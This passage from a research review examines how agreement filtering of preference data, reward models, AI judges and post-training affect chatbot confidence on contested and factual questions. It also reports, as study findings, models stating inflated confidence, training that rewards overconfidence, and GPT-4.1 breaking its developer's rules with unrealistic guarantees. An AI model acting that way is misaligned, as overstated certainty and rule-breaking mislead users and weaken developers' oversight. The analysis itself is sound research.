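| Two older reward models | 71% | 60% |
| Best first-stage model | 78% | 79% |
| Gold model | 84% | 88% |
| Best and gold models together | 86% | 92% |

The 92% is strong evidence that the filter finds real mistakes, and the benchmark results support this. In an experiment with an earlier version of the data, eight rounds of first-stage curation gave an average score of 79.0, compared with 72.2 for the same data without curation. Adding the reversed pairs raised the score from 79.0 to 83.0. Filtering with AI judges and a reward model but no human guidance gave only 74.2, so agreement among machines produced a small part of the gain.

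However, these benchmarks measure how often a reward model ranks the better response first, which doesn't depend on the size of the gap between the two scores. Liu and colleagues also suspect that training on clear preferences helps partly because the benchmark pairs have clear winners.

In theory, this kind of filter can distort confidence more than a unanimous human panel does. Suppose 60% of people prefer A on many similar pairs, and both reward models predict A. The filter removes every pair labeled B, so all the remaining labels favor A, compared with 77% under a three-person unanimity rule. Reversing the discarded labels instead has the same effect. The loss then keeps falling as the reward gap between A and B grows, so no finite gap minimizes it. People agreed with 86% of the kept labels, which corresponds to a gap of about 1.8. A reward model that learned to predict those labels with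 99% confidence would therefore be overconfident by 13 percentage points. Training may stop well before that point, but we can't tell from the benchmark scores whether it does.

### When a minority vote counts as noise

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) ran an early controlled test of filtering in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They treated a large reward model as the truth, used it to generate votes with known amounts of noise, and trained a smaller language model directly on the resulting pairs. On two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and replying in conversations, they measured how often the trained model's responses outscored the original model's.

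Their filter kept only pairs whose true scores implied a confidence above some threshold. A threshold of 80%, or a score gap of 1.39, removed more than half of the pairs but improved results for two of the three types of noise. It didn't help with the third, in which the researchers reversed labels completely at random, because those mistakes were as common on clear pairs as on close ones. A threshold of 99% made results worse by removing too much data.

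One of the two types of noise that filtering helped with closely resembles ordinary disagreement. The simulated annotator chose between responses with a probability based on their score gap, using the Bradley–Terry formula. If the higher-scoring response has a 60% chance of being chosen, the study counts the other 40% of votes as noise. That makes sense for a developer who wants the highest possible score from one fixed judge, but someone who wants to know how many people prefer each response needs those votes too. The study also gave its filter the true scores, which real developers don't have.

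### Why people prefer different responses

Whether to discard minority votes depends on what causes them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined this in HelpSteer2 and in MultiPref, a set of about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each. Annotators preferred opposite responses on 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of the MultiPref pairs, excluding cases where all preferences were slight.

The researchers read 100 pairs from each dataset that annotators disagreed on and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories, allowing more than one cause per pair. They then tested the categories on new samples. The table shows the most common categories.

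| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in poetry | 14% | 22% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

More than 75% of the disagreements involved factors like length, complexity or an unclear request. For example, someone asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response was 356 words long and the other was 53, and a person could reasonably prefer either.

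Errors are different, because an annotator who missed a false statement might change their vote after noticing it. So some of these splits are probably annotation errors. But the researchers inferred the causes by reading the responses. Unlike Weber-Genzel and colleagues, who studied sentence pairs, they didn't ask the annotators to reconsider.

A better filter could target unreliable votes. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes checking whether annotators are consistent and whether their answers change with the wording of the question. A developer could then exclude unstable answers or give them less weight, and treat the remaining disagreement as genuine.

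### How decisive reward models are on divided pairs

Zhang, Wang and colleagues also trained reward models on these datasets, starting from Llama 3 8B. One type learned to predict HelpSteer2's ratings. When it was trained on aggregated ratings, its scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points if the annotators agreed on a winner. The average gap was still 1.22 points if they disagreed, and 1.34 points on the pairs where they strongly preferred opposite responses. On pairs that most annotators called a tie, it was 0.86 points.

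Training on every annotator's vote made the models less decisive overall. For a Bradley–Terry model trained on MultiPref, average confidence in its own choice fell from 79% to 67% on agreed pairs and from 66% to 58% on ties. But this training didn't help the models identify which pairs annotators disagreed on. The researchers ranked pairs from the smallest reward gap to the largest, treating a small gap as a sign of disagreement. For Bradley–Terry models, a divided pair ranked above an agreed one 44% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than chance, whether the models learned from majority labels or from every vote.

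A single reward gap can't distinguish indifference from disagreement. The right gap is zero both when everyone finds two responses equally good and when half of people strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested distributional reward models, which predict a range of scores for each response. In one version, each score has a mean and a variance. A difference of less than 0.5 between two scores drawn from those ranges counts as a tie, and a difference of at least 1.5 counts as a strong preference. If the average difference is zero and its standard deviation is 0.3, the model predicts that 90% of people will call the pair a tie. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that only 20% will, and that 45% will strongly prefer one response or the other.

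The researchers trained this model to match the distribution of votes. It identified divided pairs with an AUC of 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, where 0.5 is chance. A model that predicted the full distribution of HelpSteer2's ratings reached 0.65. The first model was as accurate as the Bradley–Terry models, at 66% and 68%, so it gained some ability to recognize disputes without losing accuracy. An AUC of around 0.6 is still weak, and AUC measures how well the model ranks pairs, not whether its predicted vote shares are right.

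### AI judges that agree for the wrong reasons

AI judges also tend to pick a winner when people disagree. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a language model acting as a judge picked a winner on 74% of the MultiPref pairs that divided annotators and 73% of those they agreed on. On HelpSteer2, it did so on 57% of divided pairs and 65% of agreed ones. When annotators disagreed about whether a chatbot should have refused a request, the judge preferred the response that complied in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. If several judges share that tendency, filtering for agreement among them would keep these pairs with one-sided labels.

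Hossain and colleagues measured how often judges share errors. The effective number of independent judges is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges based on small open models had a correlation of 0.21, so they count as about 3.5 independent judges.

More capable judges made fewer errors but shared more of them. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were right on 91% to 93% of pairs from one benchmark. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Shared errors were 7.7 times as common as they would have been had the errors been independent.

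On the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, judges averaged only 71% accuracy, and the correlation between their errors was 0.60. With those figures, two judges would agree on about 84% of pairs and both be wrong on a quarter of those. If their errors were independent, that share would be only 14%. A single judge is wrong on 29% of pairs, so requiring two to agree lowers the error rate only slightly. Some of these errors may also be reasonable differences of opinion, since the study counts any departure from the reference label as a mistake.

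Low correlation among judges' votes doesn't guarantee a safe filter either. In one test, Hossain and colleagues reversed 20% of the reference labels, choosing pairs on which judges biased toward one answer position already supported the wrong response. When they kept only pairs on which at least 75% of the judges agreed, 21% of those labels were wrong. Yet the correlation had fallen from 0.22 to 0.07, which made the votes look more independent.

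### Measuring the calibration of reward models

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared Bradley–Terry models trained on soft labels with ones trained on majority labels. Soft labels produced smaller score gaps, as the formula predicts. The table shows results on PPE Preference, a benchmark of 16,000 human choices between chatbot responses. Most of the training votes came from people, but those in PersonalLLM came from ten existing reward models.

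| Model size and training data | Accuracy, soft | Accuracy, majority | Cross-entropy, soft | Cross-entropy, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, MultiPref | 55.6% | 56.2% | 0.696 | 0.888 |
| 1B, HelpSteer2 | 57.3% | 57.4% | 0.679 | 0.678 |
| 1B, HelpSteer3 | 59.0% | 59.0% | 0.883 | 1.002 |
| 1B, PersonalLLM | 57.5% | 58.5% | 0.759 | 1.232 |
| 8B, MultiPref | 60.4% | 59.9% | 0.663 | 0.911 |
| 8B, HelpSteer2 | 60.4% | 60.0% | 0.732 | 0.669 |

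Majority labels and soft labels gave nearly the same accuracy, but majority labels gave a clearly higher loss on three of the four datasets. A model that gave every pair 50% would have a loss of 0.693. Four of the six majority-label models had a higher loss than that even though they were right more than half the time, so they must have been badly overconfident. Soft labels reduced the problem, but four of the soft-label models still exceeded 0.693, one of them only barely.

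HelpSteer2 is the exception, possibly because its public release already excluded the most disputed examples, which would make soft and majority labels more alike. That can't explain why majority labels did better with the larger model, but this result may be due to chance.

Fang and colleagues then used the reward models to improve a small language model. When the reward models picked the best of up to 64 responses, soft and majority labels worked about equally well, as expected when only the order of the scores matters. During reinforcement learning, the language model trained with majority-label scores soon got worse, as measured by a separate reward model. Large score gaps may have contributed, but they can't be the whole explanation, because a Gaussian reward model trained on soft labels failed in the same way.

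These results concern majority labels, not filtering. Fang and colleagues removed every exactly tied pair from all their training sets, including those with soft labels.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied responses that people disagreed about. They collected 25 human judgments on each of 750 responses and 500 response pairs, all for open-ended requests such as writing a metaphor about time. The scores from six leading reward models correlated less with average human ratings where people disagreed most. Jiang and colleagues describe this as poor calibration, but a correlation doesn't compare a model's predicted probabilities with the share of people who preferred each response. The correlation would also tend to be lower among divided pairs for any model, because the average preferences for those pairs are all close to the middle, which leaves little variation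 to predict.

None of these studies trained the same reward model with and without agreement filtering and compared its probabilities with vote shares on divided pairs. Existing data would allow this test. MultiPref has four votes per pair, which is enough to apply a unanimity filter, and the 500 pairs with 25 votes each could serve as an unfiltered test set.

### Training on probabilities instead of verdicts

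Developers who use AI judges can keep some of the uncertainty by training on the judge's probabilities. *Constitutional AI* (Bai et al., 2022) used this approach when it introduced Anthropic's method of training a chatbot with AI feedback based on written principles. A judge model read a principle and two responses, labeled A and B, and chose between them. The researchers trained on its probabilities for the two letters (soft labels), which worked much better than training on its choice alone (hard labels). They suspected this was because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated.

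The judge's probabilities became far more extreme when it wrote out its reasoning first, because the reasoning usually ended by naming a winner. Bai and colleagues limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, because without the limit the chatbot learned to give more extreme responses. A limit of 60% caps the target reward gap at 0.41, the right value for a true 60/40 split. But a pair that everyone would agree on can then get the same target as a 60/40 pair, so the limit controls overconfidence without distinguishing the pairs people dispute from those they don't.

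*Judging with Confidence* (2025) instead trains judges to state the share of votes that each response would receive. It compares two ways of allocating 50,000 votes: ten votes on each of 5,000 prompts, or one vote on each of 50,000. Using one vote per prompt works in principle for the same reason that sampled labels do. In the large-scale experiments, though, the votes came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, another language model, so a judge that matches them may not match people.

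Another option is to use several reward models and count how many prefer each response. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proves that a small group can be enough. If each annotator's preferences follow some scoring function, there is a group of k such functions whose vote shares have an average squared error of at most 1/(4k). With 25 functions, the bound is 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of ten percentage points. The functions have to disagree where people disagree, and they can't learn to do that from a dataset that contains only unanimous pairs.

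## Do language models express too much certainty on contested questions?

When language models answer the same opinion question many times, their answers vary far less than people's do. The training that turns a model into a chatbot reduces this variation and also makes models overconfident on factual questions. But researchers have rarely measured how much confidence chatbots state on contested questions, and no experiment appears to have isolated the effect of training only on high-agreement examples.

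### Four ways to express uncertainty

Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "Should our city cap rent increases?" Its certainty could show up in four ways:

- The probability of the answer token. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. If the user asks for one word, "yes" might have a probability of 90%.
- The spread of repeated answers. If the user asks the question 100 times in separate conversations, about 90 of the replies might be "yes".
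- A number the model states. Asked how confident it is, the chatbot might write "75%".
- Hedging in its wording. Asked for a paragraph, it might write that the answer depends on the city and on what residents care about.

In this example, an answer's probability matches how often the chatbot gives it, because the chatbot picks each token at random according to its probability. The two differ at a temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most likely token, so an answer with a probability of 55% would appear 100 times out of 100. They can also differ when the model writes out its reasoning first, because the reasoning has often settled the answer before the model states it. The stated number and the hedging are ordinary text, and they need not match the token probabilities or each other.

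### Three questions in one

The question about rents has a factual part, an interpretive part and a value part, and they call for different kinds of certainty.

The factual part of the debate over a rent cap is whether it would reduce the number of homes for rent. Suppose the evidence makes this 80% likely, but only 40% of the public believe it. A chatbot that copied public opinion would say 40%. If it did that for many similar claims, 80% of them would turn out to be true, so its confidence would be 40 percentage points too low. The share of people who believe a claim isn't the probability that it is true, though disagreement among people who have studied the evidence is a good reason to be less confident.

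The interpretive part of the question is whether "cap" means a freeze or a yearly limit slightly above inflation. People's disagreement is useful here because it shows how likely each reading is. A chatbot can answer for the most common reading and say so, answer for both, or ask which one the user means.

The value question is whether protecting current tenants is worth making it harder for newcomers to find a home. Two people can accept the same forecasts and still disagree about this. If a chatbot answers "yes, 95%", no outcome could show whether 95% was the right number. Even if value questions have correct answers, disagreement among informed people suggests that this one is hard to find, which is a reason to doubt the 95%. The chatbot could instead describe how and why opinions differ, or argue for one side while stating which value the argument depends on.

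| Form | What it should match on the factual part | What it should match on the value part |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | How often such answers are right | The split in opinion, if the model is standing in for a group of people |
| Repeated answers | Can be the same every time | The split in opinion, if the model is standing in for a group of people |
| Stated number | The chance that the claim is true | The share of people who hold a view, labeled as such |
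| Hedging | The strength of the evidence | How far the answer depends on values |

Giving the same answer every time to a factual question isn't overconfident in itself. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and one has a 70% chance of being right. A chatbot that always gives that answer is right 70% of the time, while one that gives the other answer in 30% of its replies is right only 58% of the time. A model's answers to the same question need to vary only when it is supposed to represent many people.

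### Reproducing opinions and describing them

Some researchers use language models in place of survey respondents and can then compare the models' answers with those of real people. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) did this with three pairs of open models in *Emulate or Estimate?*. Each pair had a base model, trained only to predict text, and a post-trained version, further trained to be a chatbot.

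The researchers used 59 questions about the economy from a Pew Research Center survey, each with four possible answers. In one task, the model gave interview answers as if it were a participant, and a second language model sorted those answers into the four options. In the other, the model estimated what share of people chose each option. The researchers repeated both tasks for the general public and for six groups, such as Democrats and Protestants. The table gives the average distance from the real shares, calculated with the same formula as DistCE, which is half the sum of the absolute differences.

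| Model | Reproducing, base | Reproducing, post-trained | Describing, base | Describing, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

Giving all four options the same probability would score 0.271. The post-trained models did much worse than that when they answered as participants, even with the temperature raised to 1.5 to encourage variety. But two of the three described opinion better than their base models did. Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model that was tested only on describing opinion, scored 0.142.

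The base models weren't good at reproducing opinion either. By this measure they beat the equal-probability baseline in only 11 of 21 comparisons, though they beat it in 20 of 21 on a second measure that gives partial credit for choosing a neighboring option. They also shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size. The post-trained models roughly doubled those differences, so a chatbot playing a Republican tends to exaggerate how Republicans differ from other groups.

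Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found an even narrower spread in GPT-4o, a 2024 model. They gave it short descriptions of people (race, sex, age, education, income and party) and asked it to answer survey questions as each person. They paired 20 questions with five of these personas and ran each of the 100 combinations 50 times. The model gave the same answer all 50 times in 57 of the combinations, and more than 90% of the time in 80 of them.

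A real person would probably also repeat an answer, but the six details fit thousands of people who don't all agree. Even if 95% of those people would choose the same answer, 50 picked at random would all choose it only 8% of the time.

Across 100 survey questions, the answers from 100 personas were 0.46 away from the real shares on average. When Jang and colleagues asked the model to estimate the shares directly, the distance fell to 0.22. Choosing personas to match the actual respondents didn't help (0.48), so a poor mix of personas doesn't explain the gap. Varying the order of the options and the wording of the question between calls reduced the distance from 0.46 to 0.36.

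A simpler test used a prompt asking the model to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. The model answered A in all 200 calls. On some of these tests, the top answer's raw score was more than 14 points above the next one's, which corresponds to odds of over a million to one. A 70/30 split needs a gap of 0.85. To reduce the gap that far, a user would have to set the temperature to about 17, but the highest setting available was 2. The model could also describe the 70/30 split correctly, but the split was in the prompt, so this is weak evidence of knowledge compared with the survey results.

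Both studies show that a chatbot can estimate public opinion fairly accurately even when its own answers hardly vary. A user who wants to know how people divide on rent caps would therefore do better to ask for an estimate of the split than to ask the question repeatedly and count the answers. Neither study shows that an ordinary answer about rent caps would sound too certain, because a chatbot could write the same balanced paragraph every time.

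### Confidence on questions with known answers

The strongest evidence that post-training damages calibration comes from factual questions. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five pairs of base and post-trained models on 22,267 trivia questions, measuring a model's confidence in an answer as the geometric mean of its token probabilities. After post-training, expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.018 to 0.262 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.017 to 0.264 for Mistral Nemo 12B. The other three pairs had ECEs between 0.04 and 0.10 before post-training and between 0.37 and 0.40 after it.

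The exact effect sizes are uncertain because the paper's results conflict. In its main results, post-training lowers the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 55.3% to 45.6%, but in the breakdown by dataset, it raises accuracy on both datasets. Expected calibration error (ECE) rises greatly in both sets of results.

Post-training could have made the models overconfident only within the chat format, which marks who wrote each message. To check this, Huang and colleagues gave three post-trained models the bare question without that format. The models still made 4 to 14 times as many errors with at least 95% confidence as their base models. The chat format did make the problem worse. Removing it eliminated more than half of the confident errors for two of the models, but most remained for the third, Mistral 7B.

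Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the effects of post-training and the chat format on multiple-choice exam questions. For six pairs of models, post-training raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of the answer-token probabilities by an average of 13.1 percentage points, and the chat format added another 2.7.

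The researchers also asked the models to judge each of the four options separately. The models gave a percentage, chose from seven phrases between "very low" and "very high", or said whether the option was correct, in which case the researchers took the probability of the word "true" as the model's confidence. The post-trained Llama 3.1 70B had an ECE of 0.11 with answer-token probabilities and 0.41 with stated percentages. Part of this gap comes from the task, because token probabilities for the four options have to add up to 100% and separate judgments don't. Depending on the method, the models' confidence in the four options added up to between 198% and 315%, although only one option could be right.

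Confidence also depended on who appeared to have given the answer. When the answer was in the chatbot's own message, stated percentages averaged 18 points higher and verbal ratings 27 points higher than when the same answer was in the user's message. GPT-5.2, a commercial model, showed the same effect, with differences of 11 and 22 points. Moving the answer into the user's message is therefore an easy way to get a more realistic confidence score.

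None of this evidence covers contested questions, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues say it is unknown whether the effect carries over to subjective tasks. The closest evidence is the tweet-labeling study by Reiter and colleagues, in which stated confidence poorly predicted whether an individual annotator would agree. Chatbots probably also state too much confidence on the factual parts of contested questions, since they do so on other factual questions. There is little evidence about the parts that depend on values.

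### Is agreement filtering the cause?

Agreement filtering could contribute to the narrowing, but developers change many other things when they turn a base model into a chatbot. Two studies tracked the change through the stages of training, using models whose developers had published every stage. Jang and colleagues measured how far OLMo 2's answers were from the splits the prompts asked for. Huang and colleagues counted confident answers from Tülu 3, a post-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B. The last column, calculated from their counts, shows what share of the answers given with at least 95% confidence were wrong. A calibrated model would get at most 5% of those answers wrong.

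| Stage of training | OLMo 2, distance from requested split | Tülu 3, confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 | 4% |
| Example answers | 0.321 | 8% |
| Preference pairs | 0.411 | 12% |
| Rewards for checkable answers | 0.442 | 13% |

Both measures got worse at every stage. The preference-pair stage accounts for about two fifths of the total increase in both columns. Filtering for agreement among raters would matter most at this stage, so even if filtering caused the whole increase there, most of the total increase would have other causes. But the stages build on one another, so the table can't show what each would do alone.

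The first of these other causes is training on example answers. Developers usually show the model one good answer to each prompt. If many people with different views wrote these answers, each would work like a sampled label, and the model could learn the spread of views. But if a small team or a single language model writes them all, they will cover only a narrow range of views, even if nobody filters them. The range of Mistral 7B's answers narrowed considerably after post-training that its developer describes as using only example answers.

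Reinforcement learning also favors a single best answer, even with perfect and unfiltered votes. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer B, and the model earns one point whenever a randomly chosen person prefers its answer. It earns 0.6 points on average if it always gives A, but only 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 if it gives A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. The penalty for moving away from the original model limits this narrowing, but the reward always pushes toward A. Answers also narrowed in the last stage in the table, which uses no raters' votes and instead rewards answers that a computer can check, such as solutions to math problems.

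A third possible cause is that raters dislike hedging. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* tested this in reward models, which learn from raters, by adding a high confidence score (7 to 10) to one copy of a response and a low score (0 to 3) to another. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, even when the response was bad. Reinforcement learning with such a reward model teaches a chatbot to state high confidence whether or not it is right. Retraining the reward model to prefer low confidence on bad responses lowered the resulting chatbot's ECE by 6.4 percentage points on a set of math problems.

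Additional training doesn't narrow answers by itself. Qwen2.5-Coder, which was trained further on a large amount of text and code but not to follow instructions, was 0.168 away from the requested splits, compared with 0.203 for the base model and 0.540 for the chatbot version.

Agreement filtering is most likely to matter when training on preference pairs. Many developers use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. Huang and colleagues point out that the DPO loss for a pair always falls as the model favors the preferred response more strongly, so nothing limits how strong that preference can become. Conflicting labels on similar pairs would limit it, but agreement filtering removes them.

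Huang and colleagues also tested a version of DPO that caps how strongly the model can favor the chosen response over the rejected one. It made 35% fewer confident errors than standard DPO after eight passes through the data, but only 2.4% fewer after one pass. The lack of a cap therefore causes overconfidence in long training runs, but seems to matter much less in short ones.

Researchers could isolate the effect of filtering by starting with one model and a set of preference pairs that each have several votes, such as MultiPref. They would train one copy on only the unanimous pairs and another on an equally large random sample of pairs, using one randomly drawn vote for each. Since filtering acts like a weaker penalty, they should compare the copies when both have moved equally far from the starting model. They would then measure all four forms of uncertainty on questions with many human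 votes. If both copies became equally narrow, the training objective would explain this better than the filter.

### Rewarding a model for stating the split

Developers can also train a model to report disagreement. In *SHALA-LLM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach Qwen2.5-Omni 7B to write out the share of annotators who would choose each label. On ChaosNLI, they compared rewards for matching the votes with a reward equal to the model's stated probability for the majority label. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon distance from the votes, which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 when the two distributions don't overlap.

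| Reward | Distance from votes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.375 | 60.3% |
| Probability of the majority label | 0.477 | 69.9% |
| Match with the votes | 0.192 | 73.6% |
| Match with the votes, weighted by disagreement | 0.181 | 76.8% |

Training on the majority label made the model more accurate but moved its stated probabilities further from the votes. Rewarding the model for matching the votes improved both its accuracy and how closely its probabilities fit the votes.

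However, the comparison changes both the scoring rule and the labels. The majority-label reward rises linearly with the stated probability, so the best strategy is always to state 100%. This would be true even if the researchers had drawn a random vote each time, just as always giving A earned the most in the reinforcement learning example. Some of the damage therefore comes from the scoring rule rather than from discarding the minority votes. A Brier score against the majority label would have been a fairer comparison.

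Weighting by disagreement probably has less effect than the table suggests. The training method generates four answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. All four answers concern the same pair, so they have the same weight, and the division cancels it. For example, a weight of one half turns rewards of 0.6 and 0.8 into 0.3 and 0.4, but both sets become −1 and +1 after the adjustment. The weight matters only when it is close to zero because annotators are almost unanimous. Wu and colleagues ran each version once, so the improvement from 0.192 to 0.181 could be chance.

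One example shows that the method still needs much improvement. The passage says that economists tired of clever analyses and turned to collecting data, and the statement to be judged is that they tired of both. Annotators split 45% for entailment, 17% for neutral and 38% for contradiction. The untrained model assigned 100% to contradiction, while the trained model assigned 20% to entailment, 50% to neutral and 30% to contradiction. Training roughly halved the distance from the annotators' votes (DistCE fell from 0.62 to 0.33), but the trained model's top choice was the label that the fewest annotators chose.

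This training could help with the interpretive and value parts of a contested question, where a user may want to know how people divide, but it would be the wrong target for the factual part. It also trains chatbots to describe the range of opinion, which they already do better than reproducing that range across repeated answers. Wu and colleagues tested only tasks with a fixed set of labels, so we don't know whether a model trained this way would write more balanced paragraphs. To make repeated answers vary properly, Jang and colleagues suggest rewarding groups of answers together, because rewarding each answer separately favors repeating the best one.

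### What developers ask for, and the opposite mistakes

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks for something close to this separation of facts and values. It asks its Claude models to base their uncertainty on evidence and sound reasoning, even where that conflicts with the positions of official bodies, and to avoid conveying more or less confidence than they have. It also asks them to offer balanced perspectives where relevant and to be wary of promoting their own views. One reason is that a chatbot talking with a very large number of people could make their views more alike in a way that one person couldn't.

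Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic also trains Claude for "political even-handedness", which includes treating competing viewpoints with equal depth. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behavior. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, one version included rules to assume an objective point of view, present perspectives from any point on an opinion spectrum, and express uncertainty.

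These rules can conflict. Treating two viewpoints with equal depth suits the value part of the rent question, but it can create false balance on the factual part. If the evidence makes a claim 95% likely and a chatbot presents it as an open question with two equal sides, the chatbot is underconfident by 45 percentage points, which is as large an error as stating 95% when the right answer is 50%. Deciding what context to include can also be contentious, an objection that TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* raises to OpenAI's rules.

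In its document, Anthropic also warns against needless hedging. It counts deliberately vague answers that avoid controversy as a breach of honesty, and asks Claude to be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic". Simple attempts to reduce overconfidence can easily cause such hedging. When Huang and colleagues told a model to answer "I do not know" unless it was completely confident, it made only 5.6% fewer confident errors and kept only 65.2% of its correct answers.

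Models also don't always follow their developers' published rules. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against the developers' rules, using the developers' own models as judges, and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. In one example, GPT-4.1 broke a rule about being rationally optimistic by making unrealistic guarantees.

A test of certainty on contested questions would need to score the factual and value parts separately, because a single average could give the same score to chatbots that fail in opposite ways. A chatbot that answers "people disagree about this" to everything would score well on the value parts and badly on the factual ones, while one that gives a firm verdict on everything might do the reverse.
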